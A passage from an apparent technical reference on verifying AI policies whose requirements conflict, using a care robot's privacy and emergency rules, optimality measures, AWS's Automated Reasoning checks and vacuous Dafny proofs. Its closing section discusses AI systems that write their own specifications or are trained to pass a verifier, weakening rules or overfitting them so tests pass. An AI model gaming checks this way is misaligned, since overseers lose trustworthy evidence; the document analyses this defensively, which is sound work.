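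The policy r = c breaks R1 or R2 with probability at most 0.18, and no policy can do better. It therefore qualifies if the care home requires both rules to hold over 100 steps with probability at least 0.8. If the care home requires 0.9, no policy qualifies, and the developers should stop looking for one. They could still certify r = c at 0.9 for up to 52 steps at a time.

Suppose the modellers can say only that the probability of a coincidence is at most 0.002 at each step, whatever has happened before. The guarantee for r = c still holds, but the limit on all policies does not, because coincidences may be much rarer than 0.002.

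Independence is the premise most likely to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/n. The calculation that both fail with probability at most 1/n² assumes the failures are independent. A patient may be more likely to fall while getting dressed, which is also when the light is on. If half of all calls come while the light is on, the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.39, and if all of them do, to 0.63.

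Dependence between steps can lower the bound instead. If the staff set the light once for the whole period, it is on for all 100 steps with probability 0.2. Call and light still coincide with probability 0.002 at any given step, but conflicts can occur only in the fifth of periods when the light is on. The probability of at least one conflict is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 0.13.

The world model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has quantified. If it is wrong with probability at most one in a thousand at each step, it is right throughout the 100 steps with probability at least 0.90. The true probability that r = c breaks a rule could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.28.

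## Guarantees obtained by ranking or weighting the requirements

The probability of breaking a rule within 100 steps is 0.18 both for a robot that answers every call and for one that stays out whenever the privacy light is on. Choosing between them requires deciding which rule should yield when the two conflict. A program can then search for the policy that breaks the rules least, and a verifier can try to prove that no other policy does better. The resulting guarantee depends on how the program measures violations and which policies it compares.

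### Ranking privacy and clinical care

The simplest measure counts the steps at which the robot breaks each rule. Suppose again that a call comes with probability 0.01 at each step and the light is on with probability 0.2, independently. If the care home ranks R2 above R1, the program first minimises the expected number of R2 violations, then minimises the expected number of R1 violations among the policies that achieve the first minimum. The policy r = c never breaks R2. It breaks R1 only when a call comes while the light is on, and any policy that answers every call must also break R1 at those steps, so r = c is optimal. If R1 is ranked above R2, the same reasoning gives r = c ∧ ¬p.

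| Ranking | Optimal policy | Expected R1 violations in 100 steps | Expected R2 violations in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 above R1 | r = c | 0.2 | 0 |
| R1 above R2 | r = c ∧ ¬p | 0 | 0.2 |

The expected total number of violations per 100 steps is 0.2 under either ranking, because a coincidence has probability 0.002 at each step and causes exactly one violation. The ranking affects only whose rule the robot breaks. Over a thousand periods of 100 steps, the patients will experience either about 200 intrusions or about 200 steps at which an emergency call goes unanswered.

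(Both rules also let the robot wait in the room while the light is off and nobody calls, so other policies tie with these two. A preference for fewer steps in the room breaks the tie.)

### Hard and soft requirements

*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) ranks policies without using probabilities. It divides the specification into hard requirements, which the policy must meet whatever the environment does, and soft ones, which it should meet as far as possible. Finding the best such policy is called the maximum realizability problem. The problem has no solution if no policy can guarantee all the hard requirements.

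"As far as possible" needs a scale. For a soft requirement of the form G φ, where φ is a safety property, the scale has four grades:

| Grade | What the policy guarantees on every trace | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds at every step | (1, 1, 1) |
| FG φ | φ holds at every step from some point on | (1, 1, 0) |
| GF φ | φ holds again and again | (1, 0, 0) |
| None | None of these | (0, 0, 0) |

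In one example, a restaurant robot must keep visiting the VIP area but should never enter the staff office, which contains the key to that area. A robot that fetches the key once achieves the grade FG for staying out of the office. One that keeps going back achieves only GF, so the method prefers the first.

Dimitrova and colleagues compare policies on several soft requirements by adding up the values entry by entry and comparing the totals from left to right, so a later entry matters only if all earlier ones are equal. Their main example is a robot that serves two tables. Under the two soft requirements, the robot should be at a table one step after that table requests service. Under a hard requirement, it can't be at both tables at once. If both tables request service at every step, the robot has to violate one of the soft requirements each time.

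- A robot that always gives table 1 priority meets that table's requirement fully, with value (1, 1, 1). Table 2 may never get service, so its value is (0, 0, 0). The total is (1, 1, 1).
- A robot that alternates between the tables meets each requirement again and again. Each has value (1, 0, 0), so the total is (2, 0, 0).

The alternating robot wins because its first entry is larger, 2 compared with 1. It is also optimal, since no robot can serve one table at every step from some point on and still return to the other. If the comparison ran from right to left, the robot that favours table 1 would win instead. Dimitrova and colleagues consider both orders reasonable and leave the choice to the application.

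The same scale gives a worrying result for the care robot, even though alternating seems fair in a restaurant. If R1 and R2 are both soft and unranked, r = c and r = c ∧ ¬p each have a total of (1, 1, 1). A robot that enters every second time call and light coincide, and stays out the other times, has (2, 0, 0). The program would therefore select a robot that ignores half of these emergency calls. Leaving the rules unranked doesn't make the program neutral, because the scale already favors spreading violations over several rules.

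### Searching for the best policy

The search uses bounded synthesis, which considers only policies with at most b internal states. It translates the problem into true-or-false variables for the policy's transitions and outputs, and clauses that restrict them. A maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver then looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximises the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.

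Counters let the finite clauses express grades, which concern infinite traces. For each soft requirement, every situation that the policy can reach gets a number from 0 to b. Along a trace, this number may never fall, and it must rise whenever φ fails. If φ failed somewhere in a loop, the number would rise on every round and eventually exceed b. Suitable numbers therefore exist only if φ fails finitely often, which is grade FG. If the number can start at b, it cannot rise, so φ never fails and the policy achieves grade G. Another set of counters expresses grade GF.

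With n soft requirements, the soft clauses for grades G, FG and GF have weights 1, n and n² respectively. A policy that achieves a grade also receives the weights of all weaker grades. With two tables, n = 2, so the alternating robot scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the robot that favours table 1 scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In general, raising one more requirement to grade GF adds n², while the resulting losses at the other grades are at most n(n − 1) + (n − 1) = n² − 1, so the weights give the same ranking as the left-to-right comparison.

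A simpler procedure would check every combination of grades for realizability, but n soft requirements have 4ⁿ combinations. For the 23 soft requirements in the paper's largest experiment, that is about 70 trillion.

Dimitrova and colleagues prove that the policy the solver returns meets the hard requirements and has the highest value among policies with at most b states that meet them. They also prove an upper bound on the size of the smallest policy that is optimal among policies of every size, so raising b repeatedly will eventually find an optimal policy. But for a specification with only ten subformulas, this bound has more than 70,000 digits, so in practice the guarantee is limited to policies with at most b states.

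The result is also easy to interpret, because each requirement's grade is expressed as an ordinary temporal formula, and any model checker can confirm that the policy satisfies these formulas. Dimitrova and colleagues contrast this with a method by Tomita and colleagues that combines long-run averages for the soft requirements in a weighted sum. That sum doesn't show how far the policy meets any single requirement. The claim that no better policy exists is harder to check independently, since it relies on the solver having excluded every higher score.

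### Sizes and times

In one experiment, a museum guide leads visitors through two exhibitions. It has to fetch a key from the staff office before entering the second. It can get from one exhibition to the other through a library or through a passage that is sometimes occupied. The three soft requirements are to avoid the office, to avoid the library, and to avoid the passage when it is occupied.

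No policy with two, four or six states met the hard requirements. With a limit of eight states, the problem had 95,617 variables and 596,430 clauses, and the program found an optimal policy in 959 seconds. With a limit of ten states, the program timed out after one hour.

The eight-state policy scored 31 out of 39. The weights are 1, 3 and 9, and 31 is 3 × 9 + 3 + 1, so one requirement always holds and the other two are guaranteed only to hold again and again. The guide always takes the passage, so the library requirement is the one that always holds. On at least some traces the guide also keeps returning to the office forever, although it needs the key only once. Dimitrova and colleagues note that better policies exist but need more states. The certificate would be correct, but some of the violations result from the robot's limited memory, not from a conflict between the rules.

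The other experiments concern power networks in which supplies can fail. Critical loads must always have power, and the other loads should have it when possible. Some networks also have soft requirements against switching supplies too often. These four of the twelve networks show the range:

| Soft requirements | Highest possible score | Best score, 2 states | Best score, 4 states | Best score, 6 states | Time for 6 states |
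|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 seconds |
| 7 | 399 | 196 | 294 | 294 | 65 seconds |
| 11 | 1,463 | 1,343 | 1,343 | 1,343 | 3,581 seconds |
| 23 | 12,719 | 10,724 | 11,686 | Not found | Over an hour |

With four states, the program solved all twelve networks in under four seconds each, not counting formula translation, which took up to 210 seconds. With six states, ten networks finished, and none scored better than it had with four. With eight states, nine timed out. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that small policies are enough for these networks.

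A total score may not show that the policy has abandoned a requirement. In the network with seven soft requirements, each clause for grade GF has weight 49. The total score of 294 is 6 × 49, so six loads receive power again and again, while the seventh may lose it permanently.

### When the worst case hides the difference

Suppose the care home makes R2 hard and R1 soft. The environment can keep both the call and the light on forever, so every policy that meets R2 must then break R1 forever and gets the lowest grade for R1. By this measure, a robot that never leaves the room is as good as r = c, although it intrudes on the patient whenever the light is on. If R1 is hard and R2 soft, a robot that never enters the room is as good as r = c ∧ ¬p.

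An extended version of the method avoids this by letting users supply weaker versions of each requirement. The privacy officer could add G((p ∧ ¬c) → ¬r), which keeps the robot out while the light is on unless there is a call. The policy r = c meets this weaker rule, while the robot that never leaves violates it. But the officer can write the rule only after learning about the conflict, so the developers still need to compute the cores first.

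*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018), an earlier version of this work, calls a measure intrinsic if it follows from the meaning of the logic, and extrinsic if users have to supply costs, weights or priorities. The four grades are intrinsic, so stakeholders don't have to agree on numbers, but the grades can't express that an intrusion during an emergency is more acceptable than one without a reason.

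### Least-violating plans

Other methods count violations along a planned path. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) study robots given a task and a set of safety rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that this method measures a path's "level of unsafety" as the smallest number of states that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the rule. A car that spends four steps in the wrong lane has a level of four for the lane rule.

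Wongpiromsarn and colleagues arrange a self-driving car's rules in three levels. Avoiding collisions is at the top, staying on the road is second, and keeping a safe distance and staying in the correct lane share the lowest level. Weights apply only within a level, so no number of lane violations can justify a collision. Travel time matters only when choosing between paths that are equal on all the rules.

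Suppose the car can pass a parked vehicle by crossing the line for four seconds or by driving too close for three. With equal weights, it drives too close. If the distance rule has twice the weight, the penalties are four for crossing the line and six for driving too close, so the car crosses the line. If the parked vehicle leaves after an hour in the model, the car waits instead, because an hour's delay ranks as less serious than even one second over the line.

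The method measures only violations and gives no credit for exceeding a requirement. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that rewarding a larger margin could make a car leave the road to get further from other vehicles. Their version also restricts the rules to conditions on single states and single transitions, which makes finding the best path no harder than an ordinary route search. The restricted form still covers all the rules of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars.

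The theorem guarantees that no path to the goal in the model is less unsafe than the chosen one under the ranking, and that no equally safe path is shorter. But the model is deterministic, so it must include a prediction of what the other vehicles will do. A care robot would need to know every call in advance. Dimitrova and colleagues likewise distinguish planning, which finds an optimal path through a graph, from synthesis against an adversary.

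*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applies such plans to continuous motion on a real driverless golf cart. The cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane. The road curved to the right, so without the road rules the best path to the goal would have cut through the oncoming lane.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses rewards instead of levels. Each temporal formula earns a fixed reward only if the trace satisfies it, and the program looks for the trace with the highest total. Suppose the clinical rule, which is to answer every call, earns 10 and three minor rules earn 4 each. If the robot can't satisfy both the clinical rule and the minor ones, it gives up the clinical rule, because the minor rules together earn 12. The guarantee that the trace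 has the highest total is correct, but the clinician probably didn't intend this outcome.

Tůmová and colleagues also describe an earlier method that uses no numbers. It takes the requirements in order of importance and finds the longest initial part of the list that the system can guarantee against every disturbance. If the order were R1, R2, R3, R4, it would guarantee only R1, because {R1, R2} is unrealizable. If R2 were moved to the end, it would guarantee R1, R3 and R4.

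### Rulebooks

Stakeholders may be able to agree on only part of a ranking. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes rulebooks, which allow a partial ranking, and their use on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule assigns a degree of violation to every possible outcome. The ranking is a pre-order, which means that two rules can have equal priority or no defined order.

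One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the care home ranks R2 above R1, answering a call while the light is on is better than ignoring it. If it leaves the two rules unranked, neither outcome is better, so r = c and r = c ∧ ¬p are both optimal, but only in the sense that no other outcome is better. The choice of measure settles the dispute under the four grades but not under a rulebook.

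Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it. This matters if one group sets the most important priorities and others add detail later.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) builds a controller from rules ranked by priority. The car follows a reference path, and the program solves a series of optimal control problems, each made up of many small optimisation problems. The same algorithms can check whether a given behaviour passes or fails under the ranked rules. A verifier could apply this test to a finished policy, whose behaviour may break a minor rule to satisfy a more important one.

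### Trade-offs under chance

Tůmová and colleagues describe a method for Markov decision processes that gives each requirement a reward and multiplies it by the probability that the policy meets the requirement. The resulting policy is optimal on average in the model, but no single trace is guaranteed to meet any given requirement. The method uses linear programming, and its running time grows exponentially with the size of the automata that represent the requirements.

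Suppose the care robot earns a reward of 1 for keeping R1 for 100 steps and another 1 for keeping R2 for 100 steps. The policy r = c always keeps R2 and keeps R1 with probability 0.82, so its expected reward is 1.82. A robot that tosses a coin at each coincidence keeps each rule with probability about 0.905, so its expected reward is 1.81. The expected number of violations is 0.2 under both policies, but r = c scores higher because breaking the same rule again does not reduce the reward further. Maximising this reward tends to make one stakeholder bear all the violations, whereas the grades for the two tables spread them.

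If the care home wants to share the violations in a fixed proportion, it can limit the expected violations of one requirement instead of setting a reward. Suppose it allows at most 0.05 expected R2 violations in 100 steps and otherwise minimises R1 violations. The robot then answers at three out of four coincidences, which gives 0.15 expected R1 violations and 0.05 expected R2 violations. Weighting the two counts would select this policy only if the weights were equal, and then every other division would score equally well.

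### How many small violations outweigh a grave one

At a single coincidence, a ranking and a pair of weights give the same result, because the robot breaks one rule or the other once. They can differ when one choice affects many steps. Suppose the door is about to jam, and the robot must spend the next 100 steps either inside or outside the room. Inside, it would break R1 at an expected 20 steps and never break R2, while outside it would break R2 at an expected one step and never break R1.

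Let each R1 violation cost 1.

| Priority of R2 | Cost of staying inside | Cost of staying outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 10 | 20 | 10 | Outside |
| Weight 30 | 20 | 30 | Inside |
| Ranked above R1 | 20 R1 violations | 1 R2 violation | Inside |

With a weight of 10, the clinician's rule counts ten times as much, but twenty intrusions still outweigh an unanswered emergency call. A weight of 30 prevents this here, but in a care home where the light is on half the time, staying inside carries a penalty of 50, so the robot stays outside again. The same weights can therefore lead to opposite choices in two buildings.

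A strict ranking gives the same answer in both, but it ignores the size of the trade-off. If the probability of a call were one in a million per step, a robot that stayed outside would leave an expected 0.0001 calls unanswered in 100 steps. Under the ranking it would still have to stay inside, causing 20 intrusions, whereas under the weight of 30 it could stay outside. The care home could instead limit the expected number of unanswered calls and minimise intrusions within that limit.

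Weights can imitate a strict ranking if the possible losses have an upper limit, as in the MaxSAT encoding, and the weights are large enough. Dimitrova and colleagues also let users put soft requirements in strict order. With two requirements and three grades each, the lower-ranked one can score at most 3, so every grade of the higher-ranked one needs a weight of at least 4. The formula printed in the paper gives this weight only to the weakest grade, GF, and a weight of 1 to the other two. A solution that reaches the middle grade, FG, on the higher requirement and abandons the lower one then scores 5. A solution that reaches only GF on the higher requirement but fully meets the lower one scores 7, so the solver chooses it, contrary to the stated order. A verifier should check that the weights express the ranking.

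### Whether an optimal violation is a safety guarantee

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues argue that a system generally can't satisfy all its rules under all conditions, so developers need a way to allow "formally justifiable violation". An optimality proof can rule out violations that serve no purpose. When R2 ranks above R1 and the measure counts violations, the proof accepts a robot with r = c and rejects one that never leaves the room. A verifier that only reports R1 to R4 as unrealizable does not distinguish between these robots. The hard requirements keep their full guarantee because the program never violates them to satisfy other requirements.

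The best available policy may still be dangerous. If the light were on during nine calls out of ten and R1 ranked above R2, the policy r = c ∧ ¬p would still be optimal but would leave 90 per cent of emergency calls unanswered. Guaranteed-safe AI requires the probability of meeting the specification to lie in a permissible range, and optimality doesn't ensure that it does. Optimality is also easy to obtain by choosing the weights. If R2 has a weight of zero, a robot that never enters the room is optimal, so a claim of optimality means little unless the certificate records who set the ranking.

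The objection is persuasive about the word "safety". "The robot enters against the light only when a patient calls" is a safety guarantee, because it rules out specific behaviour and anyone can judge whether the exception is acceptable. From "No policy does better", the developers can conclude that further training won't remove the remaining violations. If those violations are unacceptable, the care home has to change the rules or the building, or not use the robot.

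## What the verifier should report

The care home needs to know why it has no certificate so that it can choose between changing the rules, changing the building and not using the robot. "Not verified" could mean that the policy is bad, the rules conflict or the verifier ran out of time.

A result of "verified" is just as ambiguous, because a robot that never enters the room passes R1 to R4 if the call line in the world model is dead, if the premises contradict each other, or if the robot can switch the line off before anyone calls.

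### A service with seven results

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that makes finer distinctions. It checks language models' answers against a customer's own rules, such as an employer's conditions for parental leave. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, and the service turns it into variables and logical rules. (AWS calls these rules a "policy", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.) When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into logic, and a solver compares the translation with the rules. The question usually supplies the premises, such as "full-time, 18 months of service", and the answer supplies the claim, such as "eligible for leave".

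AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven possible results. Four of them depend only on whether the claim can be true and whether it can be false, given the rules and the premises.

| Can be true | Can be false | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | VALID | The rules that prove the claim, and a scenario in which it is true |
| No | Yes | INVALID | The rules that the claim violates |
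| Yes | Yes | SATISFIABLE | One scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |
| No | No | IMPOSSIBLE | The rules that contradict the premises or each other |

A tool that checked only whether the claim can be false would return VALID in the last row too. The remaining results are TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, when the language models interpret the text differently; NO_TRANSLATIONS, when some or all of the text matches none of the variables; and TOO_COMPLEX.

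AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* attributes an IMPOSSIBLE result either to a contradiction in what the user said, such as being both full-time and part-time, or to conflicting rules. In one example, a rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave, and another makes anyone with six months of service or less ineligible. The rules conflict for a full-time employee with three months of service. Like R1 and R2, they conflict only when both triggers occur together.

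AWS suggests merging the two into a single rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months of service eligible. This removes the conflict, but no rule now covers the employee with three months, so the claim that this person is eligible becomes SATISFIABLE when it should be INVALID. Keeping the rule about short service as well would avoid this.

AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding* has an optional list of contradicting rules. Its definition does not require the list to be minimal, so the list may be larger than a core. The service also looks for conflicting rules each time it builds a rule set, so a customer can find them before a user does.

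AWS gives two accounts of which requests a conflict between rules affects. Its troubleshooting guide limits IMPOSSIBLE to requests that involve the conflicting rules, whereas *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* extends it to all requests. The narrower account fits the leave example, since an employee with ten years of service triggers only one of the rules. Two conflicting rules without triggers, such as R5 and R6, would affect every request.

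If the care home entered R1 and R2 as rules for a single step, the claim that the robot enters would be VALID for a call with the light off and IMPOSSIBLE for a call with the light on. The service's rule language has no temporal operators, so it can't express R3 directly. The service also doesn't check whether any policy can comply.

### Why IMPOSSIBLE ranks below INVALID

When an answer contains several claims, AWS gives each claim its own result and uses the worst as the overall result. Five results are ranked, from worst to best, as TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE, and VALID. The other two results have no rank.

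A good reason to put IMPOSSIBLE below INVALID is that a correction can resolve only an INVALID result. After an INVALID result, the customer's application can block the answer or send the violated rules back to the language model and ask for a correction. After an IMPOSSIBLE result, "eligible" and "not eligible" both contradict the rules, so an application that kept asking for corrections would never get an answer that satisfies them.

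The same reasoning applies to an AI system that acts. After a failed check, the developers can train another policy, but more training won't help if the requirements are unrealizable. Contradictory premises are worse because they can also invalidate certificates the verifier has already issued.

The ranking reflects how much of the verifier's output remains usable, not how dangerous the problem is. For example, a robot that knocks patients over needs attention sooner than one whose rules conflict once a year. An overall result can hide the more urgent problem. If one claim in an answer is INVALID and another is IMPOSSIBLE, the overall result is IMPOSSIBLE. An application that reacts only to the overall result might ask the user to clarify and never correct the false claim. Developers therefore need the individual results as well as the overall one.

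The service works in what AWS calls "detect mode". It returns findings without blocking anything, and the customer's application decides what to do. The application can treat each result differently, but if it blocks only INVALID answers, it will let IMPOSSIBLE ones through.

Even a VALID result covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may come back VALID, though the service will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate. The service also reports what share of its language models agreed on the translation. The models may all have made the same mistake, but the customer can at least see from this figure that the proof depends on a translation nobody has proved correct.

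### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Studies of AI-written programs often report only the share that the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what that share can mean. They rebuilt an earlier system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark ten times.

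Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent. Only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a predicate or function from the specification. On two other benchmarks, the share with such a reference was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

For the 94.7 per cent of programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the output was correct. The files contained examples of correct outputs, but in a form that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs. The example in the system's prompt had the same form, so the model may have copied it. About 93 per cent of the 1,640 programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, which suggests that most were correct, but the certificates provided little of the evidence for this.

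Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a certificate is vacuous. A postcondition that directly requires the result to be twice the input is meaningful but fails their check, while one that refers to a predicate that is true of everything passes. The check also doesn't show whether the predicate is strong enough. In one of their examples, a predicate meant to identify the largest number in a list accepts any nonnegative output, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

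The system built by Vempaty and colleagues rejects programs whose proofs don't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, as could errors in the translation or the tests. Vempaty and colleagues ask developers who issue certificates to report, alongside the acceptance rate, whether the proof refers to the specification, whether the specification captures the requirement, or, where possible, both.

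### Returning no formula

A specification can go wrong before any verifier runs, when somebody translates a sentence into a formula. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a language model proposes several formulas for a sentence and a solver orders them by strength. A search then looks for the weakest formula that still guarantees what the sentence means, with the language model judging each step. The search starts from False, which implies everything, and ends at False if none of the proposed formulas is good enough.

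Acar and Goldweber propose that the search should then report "no sufficient formalization" instead of returning the formula False. False is safe as a requirement, because every system fails it, but anything can be proved if it is used as a premise. A status message avoids this risk because it can't become a premise by accident.

The search should give the same report when every adequate formula contradicts known facts. In the paper's example, all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, and one proposed formula requires them to come from approved internet addresses. The service runs on an open network, where some legitimate requests come from other addresses, so the formula can't hold there and guarantees authentication only vacuously. The care home would have the same problem if R1 ∧ R2 were its only candidate formula for "respect privacy and answer emergencies" and it knew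 that a call would at some point come with the light on. The stakeholders would learn of the conflict from the report while they were still writing the rules.

The current implementation doesn't fully do this. It omits the test for contradictions with the context and assumes that the strongest proposed formulas are good enough. In a study of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found ten cases with no adequate formula, but only by reviewing the results by hand. They also confirmed that three formulas were too weak. There may be more, because they inspected only cases that a language model had flagged.

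### A proposed report

The format below combines the checks in the earlier sections. It is specific to this reference, not an established standard. The right-hand column gives the evidence that would let a third party confirm a negative verdict.

| Entry | What it states | Evidence for a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Whether they can all hold, together with the policy | A derivation of False and the premises it uses |
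| Requirements | Whether some trace satisfies them all | A refutation that a proof checker or a second tool can confirm |
| Specification | Whether some policy can comply | A counterstrategy |
| Vacuous passes | Which requirements hold although some part plays no role | The witness formula that holds |
| Cores | Which requirements conflict, and whether the list is complete | A counterstrategy for each core, and a policy for each set left after removing one member |
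| Surviving guarantees | The exact claims, their conditions and the premises they use | For a claim that fails, a trace that meets the conditions and breaks the requirement |
| Rankings | Which requirement yields to which, and who decided | For "no policy does better", the proof and the policies it covers |
| Unfinished checks | The tool and the time limit | None, because the answer is unknown |

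The third party can check a counterstrategy with an ordinary model-checking run, without solving the game required to find it. They connect the counterstrategy to a system whose outputs can take any value. The model checker must then confirm that every trace satisfies the premises and breaks some requirement. For {R2, R3}, it confirms that the two rules never both hold during an endless call.

A verdict of "unsatisfiable" is weak evidence by itself, because Rozier and Vardi found that some tools are unreliable. An unsatisfiable core helps, because a second tool can recheck a core of five requirements much faster than a specification of several hundred. When the premises are contradictory, the third party also needs the list of axioms the proof uses, as in the Lean audit.

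If the report has to give a single overall result, it can give the worst one, as Amazon's service does. A sensible order from worst to best would be contradictory premises, unsatisfiable requirements, an unrealizable specification, a policy that fails a realizable specification, a vacuous pass, a conditional guarantee, and a full guarantee.

If the consistency check on the premises times out, the verifier should report every pass that depends on them as unknown. It can still report a failure, because a trace that satisfies the premises and breaks a requirement also proves that the premises are consistent. The same is true of a counterstrategy whose traces satisfy the premises.

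### The care robot's report

Suppose the developers submit the policy r = c, l = r. The completed report would look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Premises | Consistent. Calls and the light may occur in any pattern, and the robot sees both before it acts. |
| Requirements | Satisfiable. The repeating three-step trace satisfies R1 to R4. |
| Specification | Unrealizable. |
| Vacuous passes | None. The policy meets R2 and R4 on every trace, and every part of both rules matters. |
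| Cores | {R1, R2}, when a call comes with the light on, and {R2, R3}, when a call never ends. There are no others. |
| Surviving guarantees | R2 and R4 always hold. R1 holds if call and light never coincide. R3 holds if calls always end. |
| Rankings | Nobody has set one. The policy always follows R2 when it conflicts with R1 or R3. |
| Unfinished checks | None. |

If the care home also accepts the earlier probabilities for calls and the light, the report can include a further result: the robot satisfies both R1 and R2 for 100 steps with probability about 0.82, and no policy achieves a higher probability.

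The entry on rankings matters most to the privacy officer. The stakeholders haven't decided which rule should yield, but the robot will act as if they had, and a plain "not verified" wouldn't reveal this. The report also distinguishes this robot from one that never leaves the room and logs every step. Both robots would have the same entries for premises, requirements, specification and cores, but the second robot's report would list R2 and R4 as vacuous passes, and that robot would break R1 whenever the light was on.

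### Refusing a certificate or attaching conditions

A strict verifier would refuse to issue any certificate until R1 to R4 were realizable. The main argument for refusing is that people remember the word "certified" and forget the conditions. Refusal also pressures the stakeholders to settle their disagreement, whereas a conditional certificate may let them put off settling it until a patient calls while the light is on.

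Conditions are also easy to find, so a conditional certificate is not very informative about a robot without an estimate of how often its condition holds. A robot that never enters the room meets all four rules if no call ever comes, so it too could receive a conditional certificate. Any robot could receive one under the condition False, which never holds. Given the probabilities above, the chance of no call in 100 steps is about 0.37, while the chance that call and light never coincide in that time is about 0.82.

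But refusal discards guarantees that are true and useful. The care home may then have to choose, without any evidence from the verifier, between a robot that answers every call and one that never moves, or it may buy a robot that nobody has tried to verify. If the requirements of most real systems conflict in some situation, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues argue that driving rules do, a verifier that refused in every such case would have little influence on which systems people use.

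If a proof relies on contradictory premises, the verifier should refuse to issue a certificate, because a guarantee whose conditions can never all hold is empty. If the requirements conflict but the premises are consistent, a conditional certificate is usually more useful, provided that it never uses the words "meets its specification". The system should be unable to make the certificate's conditions false, somebody should have checked them in the building, and a monitor should be able to observe them where possible. The certificate should also state what the robot does when a condition fails, and the people whose rule is then set aside should have agreed to this. Without that agreement, the verifier can still publish the report, but the care home shouldn't treat it as permission to use the robot.

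The verifier should also refuse if even the best policy misses a limit the care home has set, and it should report the best achievable probability as the reason.

### When the system being judged writes the specification

All this assumes that whoever writes the rules wants the verifier to catch bad policies. A model that writes its own specification, or is trained to pass the verifier, may benefit from weak requirements or contradictory premises. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training can favour whatever passes.

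AWS warns that Kiro CLI, a chat assistant that customers can use to edit their rules, may fit its changes too closely to a single failing test. For example, when a user asks it to make a test of some homework rules return VALID, it may suggest an axiom under which no homework is ever acceptable. The test then passes, but the rules become useless for other questions. AWS advises users to review such suggestions and to ask for if-then rules.

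The pressure grows when software changes the rules automatically. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced that customers can now have the service work out which changes a rule set needs to pass their tests. This can save a lot of work if people have written enough tests. But once a program has changed the rules to pass a test, passing it is no longer independent evidence that the rules are right. Customers could hold back some tests and run them only after the rules have been changed.

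Vempaty and colleagues' results suggest how selection could weaken specifications. In the rebuilt system, the pass rate on HumanEval's tests was 14 percentage points lower for programs with a postcondition than for programs without one. The gaps on the other two benchmarks were 6.5 and 9.4 points. The postconditions may not have caused these gaps, since the model may have written them for harder tasks. But at these rates, developers who kept only the programs that passed would keep a smaller share of those with postconditions than of those without.

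Using a second model to review the specification helps less if it misreads statements the same way as the first. Acar and Goldweber used the same model to propose formulas, judge them and flag suspicious results, and they acknowledge that it could misread a statement the same way each time.

The report should therefore state who or what wrote each premise and requirement. The developers should also freeze the specification before they train the policy, and the certificate should identify the version. Amazon's service already lets customers save numbered, read-only versions of a rule set.

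Another test is to submit policies known to be bad. For the care robot, these could include one that never enters the room, one that never leaves it and one that ignores every second call. If any receives the same certificate as r = c, the specification is too weak or the premises are faulty. This test doesn't require access to the model that wrote the specification, but it finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

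A model that writes the requirements could also benefit from a conflict between them. If R1 and R2 conflict and nobody has ranked them, the policy determines which one is violated, and a conditional certificate may cover either violation. The verifier should therefore accept a ranking only from the people affected by the ranking or their representative, not from the system whose violations it would excuse.
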